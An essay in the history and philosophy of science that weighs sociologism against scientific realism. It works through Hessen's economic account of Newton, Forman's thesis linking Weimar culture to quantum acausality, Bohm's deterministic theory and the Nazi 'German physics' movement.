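# Sociologism and realism about science: explaining reliable technology and social influence on physics

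## The two demands and the terms of the dispute

Philosophers, historians and sociologists have long argued about how to explain what scientists believe. Some theories of knowledge take society as the basic explanation, tracing people's scientific beliefs to their training, institutions, interests and surrounding culture. Critics call this view sociologism. Scientific realists argue that people can use science to predict eclipses and build working engines because its best theories are roughly right about the world, including things nobody can see, such as protons. The dispute goes back at least to 1931, when the Soviet physicist Boris Hessen traced Newton's physics to the economy of Newton's time.

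To settle the dispute, a theory of knowledge has to meet two demands. First, it has to explain why science works. An airliner stays up whatever its passengers believe about lift, and a vaccine protects a child who has never heard of antibodies. Second, it has to allow that society may influence the content of science. Historians, most famously Paul Forman, have argued that the culture of 1920s Germany affected how physicists understood the atom. Archival evidence should settle whether they are right, so a theory should not rule out such influence in advance.

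The two demands seem to conflict. If social causes explain why engineers believe their theory of the wing, then their society would have accepted the theory whether or not air behaves as the theory requires, and the aircraft's flight looks like luck. If engineers instead believe the theory because it is true, then social causes are needed only to explain errors, and a historian who finds politics in the making of a successful theory seems to be implying that it is wrong. Amsterdamski (1988), in *Philosophy of Science and Sociology of Knowledge*, treated the general question as one about the "aetiology" of knowledge, asking what the study of how circumstances shape our thinking tells us about the standing of the thoughts.

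The puzzle gets much of its force from the doubtful assumption that a belief has either social causes or evidential ones, but not both. Even the physicist Jean Bricmont, a severe critic of the sociologists, allows in *Science studies* (Bricmont 1997) that political, economic and even theological factors belong in any explanation of why people came to accept Newton or Darwin. He insists only that good evidence belongs in it too. An engineer may trust a theory both because her professor taught it and because of wind tunnel readings, and the professor may have had earlier readings. The two sides disagree mostly about whether such mixed explanations are coherent and which of the causes actually explains the belief.

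### Sociologism

Sociologism is the view that social facts are the fundamental explanation, or the final standard, of what counts as knowledge. Treating society as the explanation means giving a social cause for a group's beliefs, whereas treating it as the standard means holding that the group is right to believe them, since nothing beyond the group could overrule it. A sociologist might explain belief in witches entirely by social causes and still think that there are no witches.

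Polšek's *What is sociologism?* is about explanation, particularly attempts to reduce cognitive factors to social ones. His main example is the strong programme, the Edinburgh approach of David Bloor and Barry Barnes, which seeks causal explanations of all scientific beliefs, whether true or false. Polšek thinks its critics mistook a research programme for a finished theory and so took its failures as more damaging than they were.

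In *Sociologism in philosophy of science* (1972), the philosopher Joseph Agassi objected to treating society as the standard of rational belief. Philosophers had recently begun to ask "How do we know?" instead of "How do I know?", which moved the problem of knowledge from psychology to sociology. Agassi thought this greatly improved the description of science, but he saw a problem with making the same change to the question of rationality. If I ask what I should believe, one answer is that I should rely on my own reason. If we ask whether we should believe as we do, the sociological answer is that we should, because our society is as it is and ought to be as it is. This answer is circular, and Agassi called it erroneous and immoral. He found this authoritarian solution in two writers who had stressed the scientific community: Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, and Thomas Kuhn,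 the historian of scientific revolutions.

This is a good argument against anyone who says that a community's members ought to agree because the community agrees, but it does not apply to a sociologist who only wants to know how they came to agree.

Karl Popper attacked the sociology of knowledge in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His target was Karl Mannheim, who had argued that social position conditions everybody's thinking, and who looked to a "free-floating" class of intellectuals to rise above this conditioning. Reynolds (2021), in *The Sociologist of Knowledge in the Positivism Dispute*, sets out Popper's two main objections. The first is that Mannheim's method can dispose of any criticism, because the sociologist traces the critic's view to a hidden social interest instead of answering it. Popper also thought that people who believe they have shed their prejudices are often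 the most prejudiced of all. The second objection is that Mannheim looked for objectivity in the detachment of individual thinkers, whereas Popper thought it comes from scientists criticising one another. Popper returned to this point in 1961, complaining that the sociology of knowledge had missed "the social aspect of scientific objectivity".

Reynolds doubts that Popper read Mannheim fairly. Theodor Adorno, Popper's opponent in the 1961 debate, also rejected Mannheim. But Adorno saw him as a defender of the existing order, whereas Popper saw him as an enemy of liberal society, and he can hardly have been both. Mannheim had also written, much as Popper did, that those who talk most about freedom are often the most blindly subject to social forces. Popper's point about criticism holds even if he was unfair to Mannheim, and it weakens the puzzle about luck. If science is reliable because of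 how its community is organised, a social cause is part of the explanation of its success.

It also makes Popper hard to classify. Agassi counted the work of Popper and his former students as a liberal variant of sociologism, one that gives guidance on what to reject but offers no positive theory of what to believe. Jarvie (2023) suggests rereading Popper's early book on scientific method in the light of *The Open Society* and taking its "conventions" to mean social institutions.

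So the term "sociologism" has no clear boundary. People have mostly applied it to other people's views, and few of those accused of it accept the label. In education, *Sociologism, Epistemology and Educational Theory* (Bell, 1977) described philosophers defending their territory against sociologists of educational knowledge, whose reductionism seemed to the philosophers to lead to relativism about truth. By 1997, Bricmont noted, sociologists of science were often accusing each other of sociologism.

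### Scientific realism

Nearly every author defines realism differently, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* identifies a shared core idea that our best theories give true or approximately true descriptions of a mind-independent world, including its unobservable parts. A critic can reject one of the three claims in this definition and accept the others.

The world is independent of us. Protons had their mass before anyone measured it, and a change in human opinion would not alter it. Outright idealists deny this, but are rare in today's philosophy of science. A more common view, descended from Kant, is that the world scientists investigate depends partly on the concepts they bring to it. Conventions of classification don't threaten the world's independence, because people may choose where to draw the line between two kinds of thing without creating the properties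 of those things.

Theories are meant to describe that world. A realist takes a sentence about electrons at face value, as a true or false statement about electrons. Instrumentalists have traditionally taken it as a device for predicting what we will observe. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen agrees with the realist about what the sentence means, but he thinks science aims only for theories that are true about everything observable. He is agnostic about what they say beyond that.

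Realists also claim that successful theories roughly achieve that aim. This claim matters most in the dispute with the sociologists, because a science could aim at the truth and never reach it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* explains, realists often add that the predictive and engineering successes of our best theories would be miraculous if the theories were not approximately correct. They usually reserve this confidence for mature theories that were not devised to fit known data, preferably ones that have predicted something new. Most realists also grant that any particular theory could be seriously mistaken.

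A sociologist of science need not reject any of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the sociological study of science could in principle be neutral about realism, but that most work in the field is antirealist in practice. Bloor would object to that description if it meant that the world has no influence on scientists' beliefs. In Briatte (2007), *Interview with David Bloor*, he complains that critics took sociologists to mean that neither evidence nor the material world influences scientists, which he calls a "completely indefensible" reading of the strong programme. He also says that scientific theories get some things right to a certain degree of approximation.

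### Relativism as a doctrine and as a method

Philosophical relativism is the view that standards for judging beliefs are correct only relative to a community or framework. Bricmont describes a version in which a statement can be true only "for us" or "in our culture". His counterexample is the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. If the constant means anything, it had the same value in the Roman Empire as in twelfth-century China.

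Methodological relativism, by contrast, means setting aside the truth of a scientific claim while studying how people came to accept it, without denying that it is true. The sociologist Harry Collins gives the clearest example. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Dayton Miller later reported a drift of 11 kilometres per second, using an interferometer then thought to be the most sensitive yet built, and won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In *What's wrong with relativism?*, Collins (1998) does not allow the answer "because special relativity is true" to the question of why most physicists sided with Michelson and Morley. He believes that it is true, but the physicists deciding at the time did not know it in the way we do, and explaining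 the outcome of an argument by citing that outcome is circular. Trevor Pinch, who wrote with Collins, calls this kind of relativism the minimum requirement for empirical work in the field.

Bricmont objects to the method as well as the doctrine. He argues that an explanation of why people believe Newton has to include the evidence, while an explanation of why they believe astrology need not, since astrology has none, and that the sociologist must therefore judge the science. To some extent, Bricmont and Collins are arguing about different things. Collins excludes the truth of relativity, as later physics established it. Bricmont wants to include the evidence, and a historian can cite the measurements physicists had at the time without citing what later physics concluded. They still disagree about who gets to judge how strong the evidence was when the physicists themselves could not agree.

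The method does not imply the doctrine, but the same people have sometimes held both. Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, separates the two in the Edinburgh writings. The method is symmetry, the rule that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. Barnes and Bloor stated the doctrine in 1982, when they wrote that "there are no context-free or super-cultural norms of rationality".

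Bloor's 2007 account sounds milder. He told Briatte that relativism is the rejection of absolutism, and that all knowledge is conjectural, partial and open to revision. He denied ever holding that different ways of knowing the world are equally valid, and called that idea a fantasy of the critics. If relativism meant only this, most realists would be relativists, since they too think their best theories are fallible. But in the 1982 sentence Barnes and Bloor went further and denied that any norm holds in every culture. A realist can admit that current physics may turn out to be wrong and still hold that, in every culture, checking a theory against observation is a better way to find out about atoms than consulting an oracle.

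### Where society might act

External influence is an effect on science from outside its evidence and technical arguments, such as culture, politics, class, religion or funding. How much it matters depends on where it acts. Society might affect:

1. which questions scientists ask;
2. which theories they think of;
3. which theories they accept;
4. whether what those theories claim is true.

Atomic physics in 1920s Germany can illustrate all four, with invented details. Suppose an industrialist pays for research on the light that atoms emit, and physicists study that instead of another problem. This is influence on questions, and almost nobody denies that it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* grants that such influence may make science shallower and slow it down, though it also directs effort to problems that people need solved. A realist has no reason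 to object, since who paid for the research doesn't affect whether the answer is true.

Suppose a fashionable hostility to mechanical thinking prompts a physicist to imagine atoms whose behaviour has no strict causes. Here society influences which theories people think of. Many have argued that such influence is harmless, using a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between how someone arrives at an idea and how well the evidence supports it. The distinction helps, but scientists can test only theories that somebody has proposed, so a culture that makes some ideas unthinkable still limits which theories can be tested.

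Suppose next that the physicist's colleagues accept the new theory on weaker evidence than they would normally require, because it suits the mood of the time. Here society affects acceptance, which is where the problem for realism begins. In two notorious cases, the Nazi state condemned relativity because its inventors were Jewish, and the Soviet state sentenced the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov to death because his theories did not fit its ideology. Commercial sponsors, including tobacco companies, have biased research less openly. Sometimes they have biased how evidence is gathered, which does harm by changing which theory scientists accept.

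Not every effect on acceptance is a corruption, though. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never removes all risk of error, so whoever accepts a hypothesis must decide how much risk to run, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Approving a dangerous drug and withholding a useful one are different mistakes, and weighing them is partly a moral judgement. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that nobody can weigh the consequences of accepting a general law of physics, because it has too many uses, and that scientists should therefore report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. Rudner's argument is stronger for hypotheses about medicines than for hypotheses about atoms.

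The last possibility is that the mood in Germany determined whether atoms really behave without strict causes. Nothing in the other three cases implies this. Society makes some statements true, such as those about exchange rates, but a realist holds that statements about atoms are not among them. According to the *Scientific Realism* entry, writers who call scientific facts "socially constructed" usually mean that social factors substantially determine "what counts as a fact", and that different factors would probably have produced incompatible facts. But a claim counts as a fact in a community once its members accept it, so evidence about what counts as a fact is evidence about acceptance, and a conclusion about truth requires a further argument.

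### Objectivity

The word "objective" is ambiguous in a similar way. A claim is objective in one sense if its truth does not depend on us. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is objective in this sense, although nobody will ever check it. A procedure is objective in another sense if it is free from individual bias, as in a drug trial where neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug. Freedom from bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching a true answer. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* used the names product objectivity and process objectivity for a closely related pair of senses.

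In Popper's theory, scientific objectivity comes from the procedure scientists follow and doesn't require any one of them to be impartial. In a passage from *The Open Society*, quoted in idiolect's blog post *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he credits objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". A scientist may be quite certain of her theory, but her certainty only provokes her rivals to attack the theory. They judge their disputes by observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat.

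This works well against a bias that one scientist has and her rivals lack, but much less well against one they all share, since nobody is in a position to object. It also takes time. Popper conceded that a researcher's social background plays a small part in the short run, and Collins replies that the short run can last a long time, about half a century in the case of experiments on the constancy of the speed of light. If the physicists of 1920s Germany did share a mood about causality, they could have criticised one another freely, repeated every experiment, and still gone along with it until somebody from outside that culture objected.

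## Did society shape physics? Hessen on Newton and Forman on quantum mechanics, 1931 to 1971

The two most famous arguments that society shaped physics are about theories that work extremely well, so saying that social causes explain only mistakes doesn't answer either of them. In 1931 Boris Hessen linked Newton's mechanics to the shipping, mining and warfare of seventeenth-century England. In 1971 the American historian Paul Forman linked quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light that physicists worked out in the mid-1920s, to the mood in Germany after the First World War.

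### Hessen on Newton

Hessen, a Marxist, presented his argument at a congress on the history of science in London. He started with the needs of the economy in Newton's time. Merchants wanted bigger, steadier ships and a reliable way to find their longitude at sea. Mine owners wanted to pump water out of deep shafts and ventilate them. Gunners wanted to know where a cannonball would land, which depends on how bodies fall and how much the air slows them. Hessen then matched these problems to the contents of Newton's *Principia* (1687). Its second book deals with motion through resisting fluids and the pressure of liquids. Its third covers the tides and the motion of the Moon, which navigators hoped to use as a clock.

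Hessen also argued that the religious and political compromises of the English middle class explained Newton's view that God had set the planets moving. He thought Newton had no law of the conservation of energy because industry did not yet run on steam engines, which turn heat into motion and so lead people to ask how much of one they can get from the other.

Hessen's argument is strongest on the choice of problems. Charles II founded the Royal Observatory at Greenwich in 1675 to improve navigation, and Newton later drew on the observations of its astronomer, John Flamsteed. The needs of shipping therefore affected both the questions astronomers asked and the evidence they had, without making that evidence less accurate.

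But the economy does not explain why Newton's law of gravity fits the motions of the planets and the Moon. Under this law, the attraction between two bodies weakens with the square of their distance. A planet that circles the Sun at distance *r* in a time *T* accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². Johannes Kepler had found that *T*² is proportional to *r*³, which makes the acceleration proportional to 1/*r*². Newton could check this result against the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree. The Moon should therefore accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the apple's 9.8 metres per second per second, or about 0.0027. The acceleration calculated from the Moon's distance and its period of 27.3 days is the same.

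If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, shipowners would have needed a way to find longitude just as badly, but the Moon would have moved differently. Demand also does not guarantee a solution. Many people wanted gold, but Newton's decades of work on alchemy did not produce any.

Hessen may never have meant to explain the fit socially. The historian Loren Graham argued in 1985 that Hessen was answering Soviet critics who rejected Einstein's relativity as bourgeois. These critics accepted Newton's physics, so by tracing it to a bourgeois economy as well, Hessen could show them that a theory's social origins do not count against it. The Soviet authorities arrested and shot him in 1936.

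Hessen's essay offered little evidence. Kojevnikov (2022), in *Revisiting the Forman Thesis*, calls it largely declarative, a programme that others had to support with research, as the sociologist Robert Merton did in 1938. Forman argued that culture, rather than the economy, had shaped physics, and he had read an enormous number of documents.

### Forman on Germany after the war

In the 1960s Forman worked with Thomas Kuhn and John Heilbron on a project to interview the surviving founders of quantum physics and microfilm their letters. The paper that made him famous, Forman (1971), is 115 pages long. Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler (2011), in *The Forman Thesis*, report that nearly every graduate programme in the field has since taught it. It has also been read in other languages, including Portuguese, in Forman (1983), *A Cultura de Weimar, a Causalidade e a Teoria Quântica, 1918-1927*.

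The paper is about why so many German physicists renounced causality. They usually used the word to mean strict determinism, the view that, given the complete state of things at one moment, the laws of nature allow only one future. Many thought science was impossible without it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1920 that if we can know nature at all, the principle of causality must hold. Four years later Alois Gatterer, a Jesuit philosopher, asked how physicists could hope to discover the structure of the atom while secretly believing that some of what happens inside it obeys no law. Forman therefore thought that a physicist who renounced causality was close to renouncing physics, and that somebody ought to explain why so many had renounced causality.

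Forman's explanation begins with defeat in the First World War. In June 1918 German scientists still expected Germany to win and looked forward to their reward. The mathematician Felix Klein, speaking to industrialists and Prussian officials, called for research that would serve industry and the army, and the education minister announced 300,000 marks for a mathematics institute at Göttingen. The institute got its building only ten years later, with American money.

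After Germany's defeat in the First World War, many educated Germans blamed the country's misfortunes on materialism and faith in technology. They turned to a "philosophy of life" that prized intuition over analysis. Oswald Spengler's bestseller *The Decline of the West* set destiny against causality and presented the physicist, who looks for causes everywhere, as a symptom of an aging culture that fears what it cannot understand.

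Forman had once assumed that physicists would respond to such hostility by uniting to defend themselves. He changed his mind after watching American scientists around 1970 adapt to a public that had turned against them. He proposed that scientists with high prestige can ignore the likes and dislikes of the people around them. When they lose that prestige, they try to regain it by changing their public image, which can lead them to change their values and even their scientific doctrines. He called his approach "sociological" because it dealt with the pressures on physicists as a group, not with each physicist's thoughts.

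To see whether this had happened in the Weimar Republic, as historians call the German state of 1918 to 1933, Forman read the speeches that professors gave to their assembled universities and then, by custom, published. He also used letters and articles. He found a run of renunciations:

- Franz Exner, a Viennese experimenter of about 70, published lectures in 1919 in which he declared that all the laws of nature are statistical. Anyone who looked closely enough at a falling body, he wrote, would see it move upwards as often as downwards.
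- The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote in 1920 that the rigid pressure of causality was relaxing and that nature had room for independent "decisions". He brought in the quantum theory of the atom only some months later.
- Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician, said in February 1920 that physics aims to reveal the causes of atomic phenomena. When he republished the lecture in 1921, he added an appendix full of Spengler's themes and called causality incompatible with the statistical character of heat, light and electricity.
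- Walther Nernst told the University of Berlin in October 1921, on becoming its rector, that strict causality had forced the mind into "Spanish boots", an instrument of torture, and that scientists had a duty to loosen them.

The physicist Walter Schottky published a similar manifesto in June 1921, and Erwin Schrödinger delivered one at Zurich in December 1922. Reichenbach changed his mind particularly abruptly. In the late summer of 1925 he wrote that physics would have to decide whether atomic events have causes. Two or three months later he called determinism completely empty for physics, without citing any new result that had decided the matter.

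All this happened before physicists had quantum mechanics, or at least before they had absorbed it. Forman was also struck by how poor the arguments were. Nernst, for example, argued that causality probably fails because it requires exact laws and none of the laws we know is exact. This doesn't follow, because physicists in a deterministic world could also have inexact laws. Forman inferred that the speakers expected their audiences to applaud whatever they offered as a proof. He concluded that German physicists had turned against causality chiefly to bring their science into line with the values of the people around them.

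Some physicists resisted, and their protests are among Forman's best evidence that they felt pressure to conform. In a 1920 Berlin lecture on physics and other disciplines, Wilhelm Wien explicitly defended causality against Spengler. Max Planck defended it there in 1923, although he knew that much of his audience might consider his words a kind of blasphemy. Forman also used weaker evidence. In January 1920 Einstein wrote to Max Born that it was pleasant to toy with Spengler's ideas in the evening and smile at them in the morning, then immediately said how reluctant he was to give up causality. Forman suspected that the two men connected Spengler with the question of causality. But Einstein was answering Born's letter point by point, so the two remarks may be unrelated.

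Werner Heisenberg produced the first version of quantum mechanics in 1925, and Schrödinger produced another in early 1926. That summer Born proposed that Schrödinger's waves give only the probability of finding a particle in a given place. In 1927 Heisenberg argued that nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly, and he announced that quantum mechanics had definitively refuted the law of causality. He wrote that the law says we can calculate the future if we know the present exactly, and that its premise is false because we can't know the present exactly. His popular article on the subject appeared before his technical one.

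Forman thought that physicists welcomed the end of causality with relief, since they could at last tell the public what it wanted to hear. He also wrote that giving up causality was "precisely what was required" to solve the problems of atomic physics. If both claims are true, German physicists were extraordinarily lucky that the principle they gave up to improve their reputation was also one that atoms violate.

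### The reasons physicists had

The main objection to Forman, made most fully by the historian John Hendry, is that physicists gave up causality because they had been studying atoms. Hendry's *An Investigation of the Mathematical Formulation of Quantum Theory* (1978) traced the whole change from a causal physics in 1900 to an acausal one by 1930. In a 1980 article, which Kojevnikov quotes at length, he granted that physicists knew about the values of their milieu, which included a marked hostility to causality. But he denied that physicists had rejected causality on a large scale before 1925, and argued that those who did had "strong internal reasons".

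Physicists had had reasons to doubt causality for some time. Half the atoms in a piece of radium decay in about 1,600 years, but physicists could find nothing to distinguish an atom that would decay today from one that would last for millennia. Heating the radium did not change the rate. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, electrons give off light when they jump from one orbit to another, but the model does not specify when they will jump. In 1916 Einstein derived the correct formula for the radiation from a hot body by assigning each jump a probability. He had to leave the time and direction of each jump to chance, which he considered a weakness of the theory. But a physicist who used his method had a reason to wonder whether any hidden cause existed, even if he had never read Spengler.

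Physicists' difficulties grew in the early 1920s. Light spreads and interferes as waves do, yet in 1923 Arthur Compton showed that X-rays, a form of light, bounce off electrons as particles would. Physicists also failed to calculate the spectrum of helium, the second simplest atom, from orbits that obeyed ordinary mechanics. Forman acknowledged that by 1924 physicists were losing confidence in the old quantum theory for technical reasons, and said that the revolt against mechanics and the revolt against causality then reinforced each other.

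The disagreement is mostly about the years from 1919 to 1922. Forman has the stronger argument about timing. Physicists had known about radioactivity and quantum jumps for years by 1919, so these cannot explain why several people attacked causality within a few months in 1921. But Hendry was surely right that popular addresses are poor evidence about the content of physics. A rector may flatter his audience, then go back to his laboratory and work as before. A historian would need physicists' technical papers and private letters to show that they had adapted their science and not only their speeches.

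Exner is a problem for Forman for a different reason. Forman reported in a footnote that, after finishing the paper, he came across the address Exner gave as rector in Vienna in October 1908. Exner said in it that everything in nature results from chance events, so he can hardly have been adapting to the defeat of 1918. Schrödinger had been Exner's student and assistant, and he credited Exner with the idea in his Zurich lecture, which suggests that he took it from Exner.

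Some historians have used this connection to build a rival account, which they call "Vienna indeterminism". They hold that physical scientists in Vienna arrived at indeterminism through their own research and reflection before the war. Half a century after his original paper, Forman proposed to test this account against the evidence in *An Empirico-Critical Examination of "Vienna Indeterminism"*, a project for the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine in 2021 and 2022. He also suggested that the account's supporters wanted to restore the intellectual independence of physics. Even if they had this motive, they could still be right about Exner.

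The German defeat also cannot be the whole explanation, because Weyl and Schrödinger were working in Zurich, in neutral Switzerland. Kojevnikov cites a 1919 letter to Bohr in Copenhagen from Paul Ehrenfest, a physicist at Leiden. Ehrenfest reported an "uncannily intensive reaction against rationalism" among people in technology and industry, and predicted that clear-headed professors would soon face complaints from "mystical" students. Kojevnikov takes the letter as almost literal confirmation of Forman's main claim. It is good evidence that physicists noticed the mood and thought about how to respond, but Ehrenfest and Bohr were also both in neutral countries.

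### Pressure or resources

The historian Norton Wise thought that both Forman and his critics had misdescribed the relation between physicists and their culture. Forman treats the culture as an outside pressure that physicists gave in to, and his critics reply that the pressure was too weak. Wise objected that physicists are members of the culture, who read the same books as their neighbours and borrow ideas from them, often voluntarily. He proposed a model in which "resources and participation replace influences and capitulation".

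Kojevnikov argues, for example, that Soviet theorists drew on the socialist language of collectivism when they described the behaviour of electrons and atoms in solids. When atoms vibrate together in a crystal, for instance, it is often easier to treat the shared vibration as a single particle than to follow each atom. Physicists call such things quasiparticles and use them everywhere, including in countries where collectivism has little support. Socialist politics may have helped someone think of the idea, but the idea spread because it made calculations work.

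Wise's model fits the German case better than Forman's in some ways. It allows for people like Schrödinger, who attacked causality in 1922 but returned to it while developing his wave theory. In August 1926 he wrote that he no longer liked to assume that individual events are "absolutely random". By then he was recommending his theory for its *Anschaulichkeit*, its ability to give an intuitive picture of events, another quality educated Germans admired. Wolfgang Pauli moved the opposite way. He wanted to keep probability out of the fundamental laws in 1925, but a year later he was helping to put it in. Kojevnikov sees opportunism in both reversals, and concludes that the culture offered enough different values for physicists to choose whichever suited their latest work.

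Wise's model is hard to test. Almost any idea in physics resembles something in the surrounding culture, so a historian who says only that the culture supplied a resource needs further evidence that the physicist used it. Forman made a more testable claim, that physicists renounced causality because they had lost prestige. If he was right, physicists who had kept their prestige should have been slower to renounce causality.

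### How far the influence reached

If German culture did make physicists more willing to give up causality, the influence might have stopped there, or it might also have affected how they interpreted quantum mechanics in public, the theory's mathematics, or even its predictions.

The claim about readiness is the easiest to accept. Even Hendry, who warned against "naive social reductionism", agreed that the milieu had in some weak sense caused physicists' attitudes to causality.

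A 1924 paper by Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater is the clearest case in which the milieu may have affected a technical theory. They proposed that energy is conserved only on average over many atomic events, not in each one. Slater had come to Copenhagen with a less radical theory, and Bohr and Kramers persuaded him to give up particles of light and, with them, exact conservation and what he called "rational causation". Forman thought only the general feeling against causality could explain why so many Germans welcomed such a vague proposal. But Bohr was Danish, Kramers Dutch and Slater American, and none of them had to please a German university.

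When an X-ray bounces off an electron, energy is conserved in that event only if the electron recoils at the same moment. The theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater predicted that the scattered ray and the recoiling electron would usually not appear together. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger set up a counter for each and found that they appeared together far more often than chance would allow. Compton obtained a similar result, and by the summer of 1925 the theory had been refuted. Pauli was delighted. He told Kramers that without the experiments many excellent physicists would have clung to the theory, and that it might have held up theoretical physics for a long time. Even if culture had helped the theory win supporters, it could not save the theory from contrary evidence.

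The mathematics of quantum mechanics shows little sign of German culture. Heisenberg gave up trying to picture the electron's path, while Schrödinger, whose philosophical hopes were the opposite, was trying to restore a continuous, causal picture of the atom. Yet their theories are mathematically equivalent. Both give the energy levels of hydrogen as −13.6/*n*² electronvolts, where *n* is a whole number. Both therefore correctly predict the red line in hydrogen's spectrum, at a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which is emitted when an electron drops from the third level to the second.

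Physicists in Germany, Britain and the United States used the same quantum mechanics but talked about it differently. In a 1979 paper, Forman found that British scientists, who had faced less hostility than the Germans, were less committed to acausality, and that Americans were largely indifferent to the issue. The comparison is imperfect because the British and Americans mostly received quantum mechanics ready-made and had less need to argue about its foundations. But it supports Forman's view that the German enthusiasm for acausality came from something besides the equations.

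The Soviet Union offers an even sharper contrast. In 1934 Abram Joffe, the leading manager of Soviet physics, spoke at a political meeting honouring Lenin's book on philosophy. Marxists regarded causality as sacred and distrusted individualism. Joffe told his audience that quantum mechanics was statistical but causal, that it could not be visualised, and that its particles had lost their individuality. Bohr and other physicists in central Europe had been telling audiences that the theory limited causality, still allowed some intuitive picture, and preserved the individuality of atomic processes. Kojevnikov describes Joffe's choices as almost polar opposites of theirs.

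By 1984 Forman had drawn a narrower conclusion than his original paper suggested. He now found "little connection between quantum mechanics and the philosophic constructions placed on it". He argued that physicists had made the theory out to be whatever their culture obliged them to want. He called this "a statement about the physicists' statements about their description of reality", not a claim about what they did in their laboratories or about their theories as descriptions of reality.

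This removes the need for extraordinary luck. In 1971 Forman believed that atomic physics required rejecting causality, so he had to say that culture had happened to push physicists towards the truth. If the theory does not require this, they were adding an interpretation of their own. The thesis also becomes much less threatening to realists, who can accept that physicists say fashionable things about their theories at public ceremonies. But there is an argument that the interpretation matters too.

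### Bohm, Cushing and the road not taken

In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a deterministic version of quantum mechanics. In the standard theory a wave, written ψ, changes over time according to Schrödinger's equation, and |ψ|² gives the probability of finding a particle at each place. Bohm kept all of this and added that the particle always has a definite position, whether or not anyone looks. The wave steers it with a velocity

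*v* = (ħ/*m*) Im(∇ψ/ψ),

where *m* is the particle's mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ is the rate at which the wave changes from place to place, and Im means the imaginary part of the number that follows. Given the wave and the particle's starting point, this fixes its whole path.

Bohm's theory uses probabilities because nobody knows exactly where each particle starts. If the particles in an experiment start out spread according to |ψ|², the equation keeps them spread that way at every later time, so the theory gives the same statistics as the standard one. When physicists fire electrons at a screen with two slits, each electron goes through one slit while its wave goes through both. The wave guides the electrons into a pattern of stripes, and where each electron lands depends on where it started.

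Bohm's theory undermines Heisenberg's 1927 argument, because the present could determine the future even though nobody can know the present exactly. Planck had made almost the same point in 1923, when he said that it made sense to speak of a definite causal connection even if no one in the world could grasp it.

The philosopher and physicist James Cushing used Bohm's theory to make a historical argument. In *Quantum Mechanics: Historical Contingency and the Copenhagen Hegemony* (1994), he pointed out that Louis de Broglie had presented a similar theory in 1927 and soon abandoned it after other physicists criticised it. Cushing thought that if they had developed it instead, determinism could have become the orthodox view, and physicists would have had little reason to exchange it later for the acausal interpretation associated with Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. In his view, they settled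 on the Copenhagen interpretation partly because it came first and had influential supporters.

Cushing's argument connects two ideas that recur in the rest of the dispute. Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits more than one theory. Contingency is the claim that a science as successful as ours could have had different content. Cushing inferred contingency from underdetermination, arguing that accidents of history could settle which version of quantum mechanics physicists believed because the experiments fitted both.

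One objection to Cushing is that physicists might have turned against Bohm's theory in any case, because it lets the velocity of one particle depend instantly on where another is, however far away, which is difficult to reconcile with relativity. But in 1964 John Bell proved that any theory that adds hidden details of this kind and matches all the predictions of quantum mechanics must include such instant connections, so the difficulty comes from the predictions and isn't peculiar to Bohm's theory. A better objection is that the physics in Cushing's alternative history differs less from ours than it seems to. His imaginary physicists would have Schrödinger's equation, the same energy levels for hydrogen and the same stripes on the screen, and engineers among them could build the same lasers.

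They would, however, believe that nature is deterministic, while many actual physicists have believed that it is not. This disagreement is about the unobservable world, which realists claim successful theories describe approximately correctly. A realist can limit her confidence to what the rival versions share and suspend judgement on determinism. This seems sensible, but it means admitting that for decades physicists taught indeterminism as an established result when their evidence did not establish it.

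Forman's history played a small part in changing physicists' minds about acausality. In 1971 most of them still regarded it as part of the core of quantum mechanics. As Carson and colleagues recount, the work of Bohm and Bell then made room for several interpretations, including causal ones. Bell knew Forman's paper, and it may have encouraged him to challenge the orthodox view. In this case, a historian's account of social influence on a belief helped physicists see that they had accepted it too easily.

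Forman later studied how military money steered American physics, and sociologists of the strong programme made the Weimar paper one of their favourite examples. Kojevnikov considers it out of date to call the thesis controversial, since historians now accept that culture conditions science "almost to the point of carrying no burden of proof". Forman, however, complained in his CHSTM project that historians never cite him without signalling reservations. Perhaps they accept the general lesson but doubt this particular case. That would be odd, because the general lesson rests on particular cases, each of which still needs proof. Kojevnikov also points out that if all knowledge is local, it becomes harder to explain how it spreads. Quantum mechanics spread from Göttingen to Cambridge, California and Leningrad within a few years, though the philosophy that came with it changed in almost every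 country it reached.

### "German physics"

Physicists who defended causality in the Weimar years risked a cold reception, but under the Nazis they could lose their careers for teaching the wrong theory. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, two Nobel Prize winners and early supporters of Hitler, led a movement for what they called "German physics". Lenard held that science, like everything else people produce, depends on race. The movement prized experiment and intuition, and its members attacked relativity and much of quantum theory as abstract, Jewish inventions.

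They did great damage to physicists. The government had already driven Jewish scholars, including Born, from the universities in 1933. In 1937 the newspaper of the SS called Heisenberg a "white Jew" for defending Einstein's physics, and he spent about a year under investigation before Heinrich Himmler cleared him. Arnold Sommerfeld had wanted Heisenberg to succeed him as professor of theoretical physics at Munich, but in 1939 the post went to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer who opposed modern theoretical physics.

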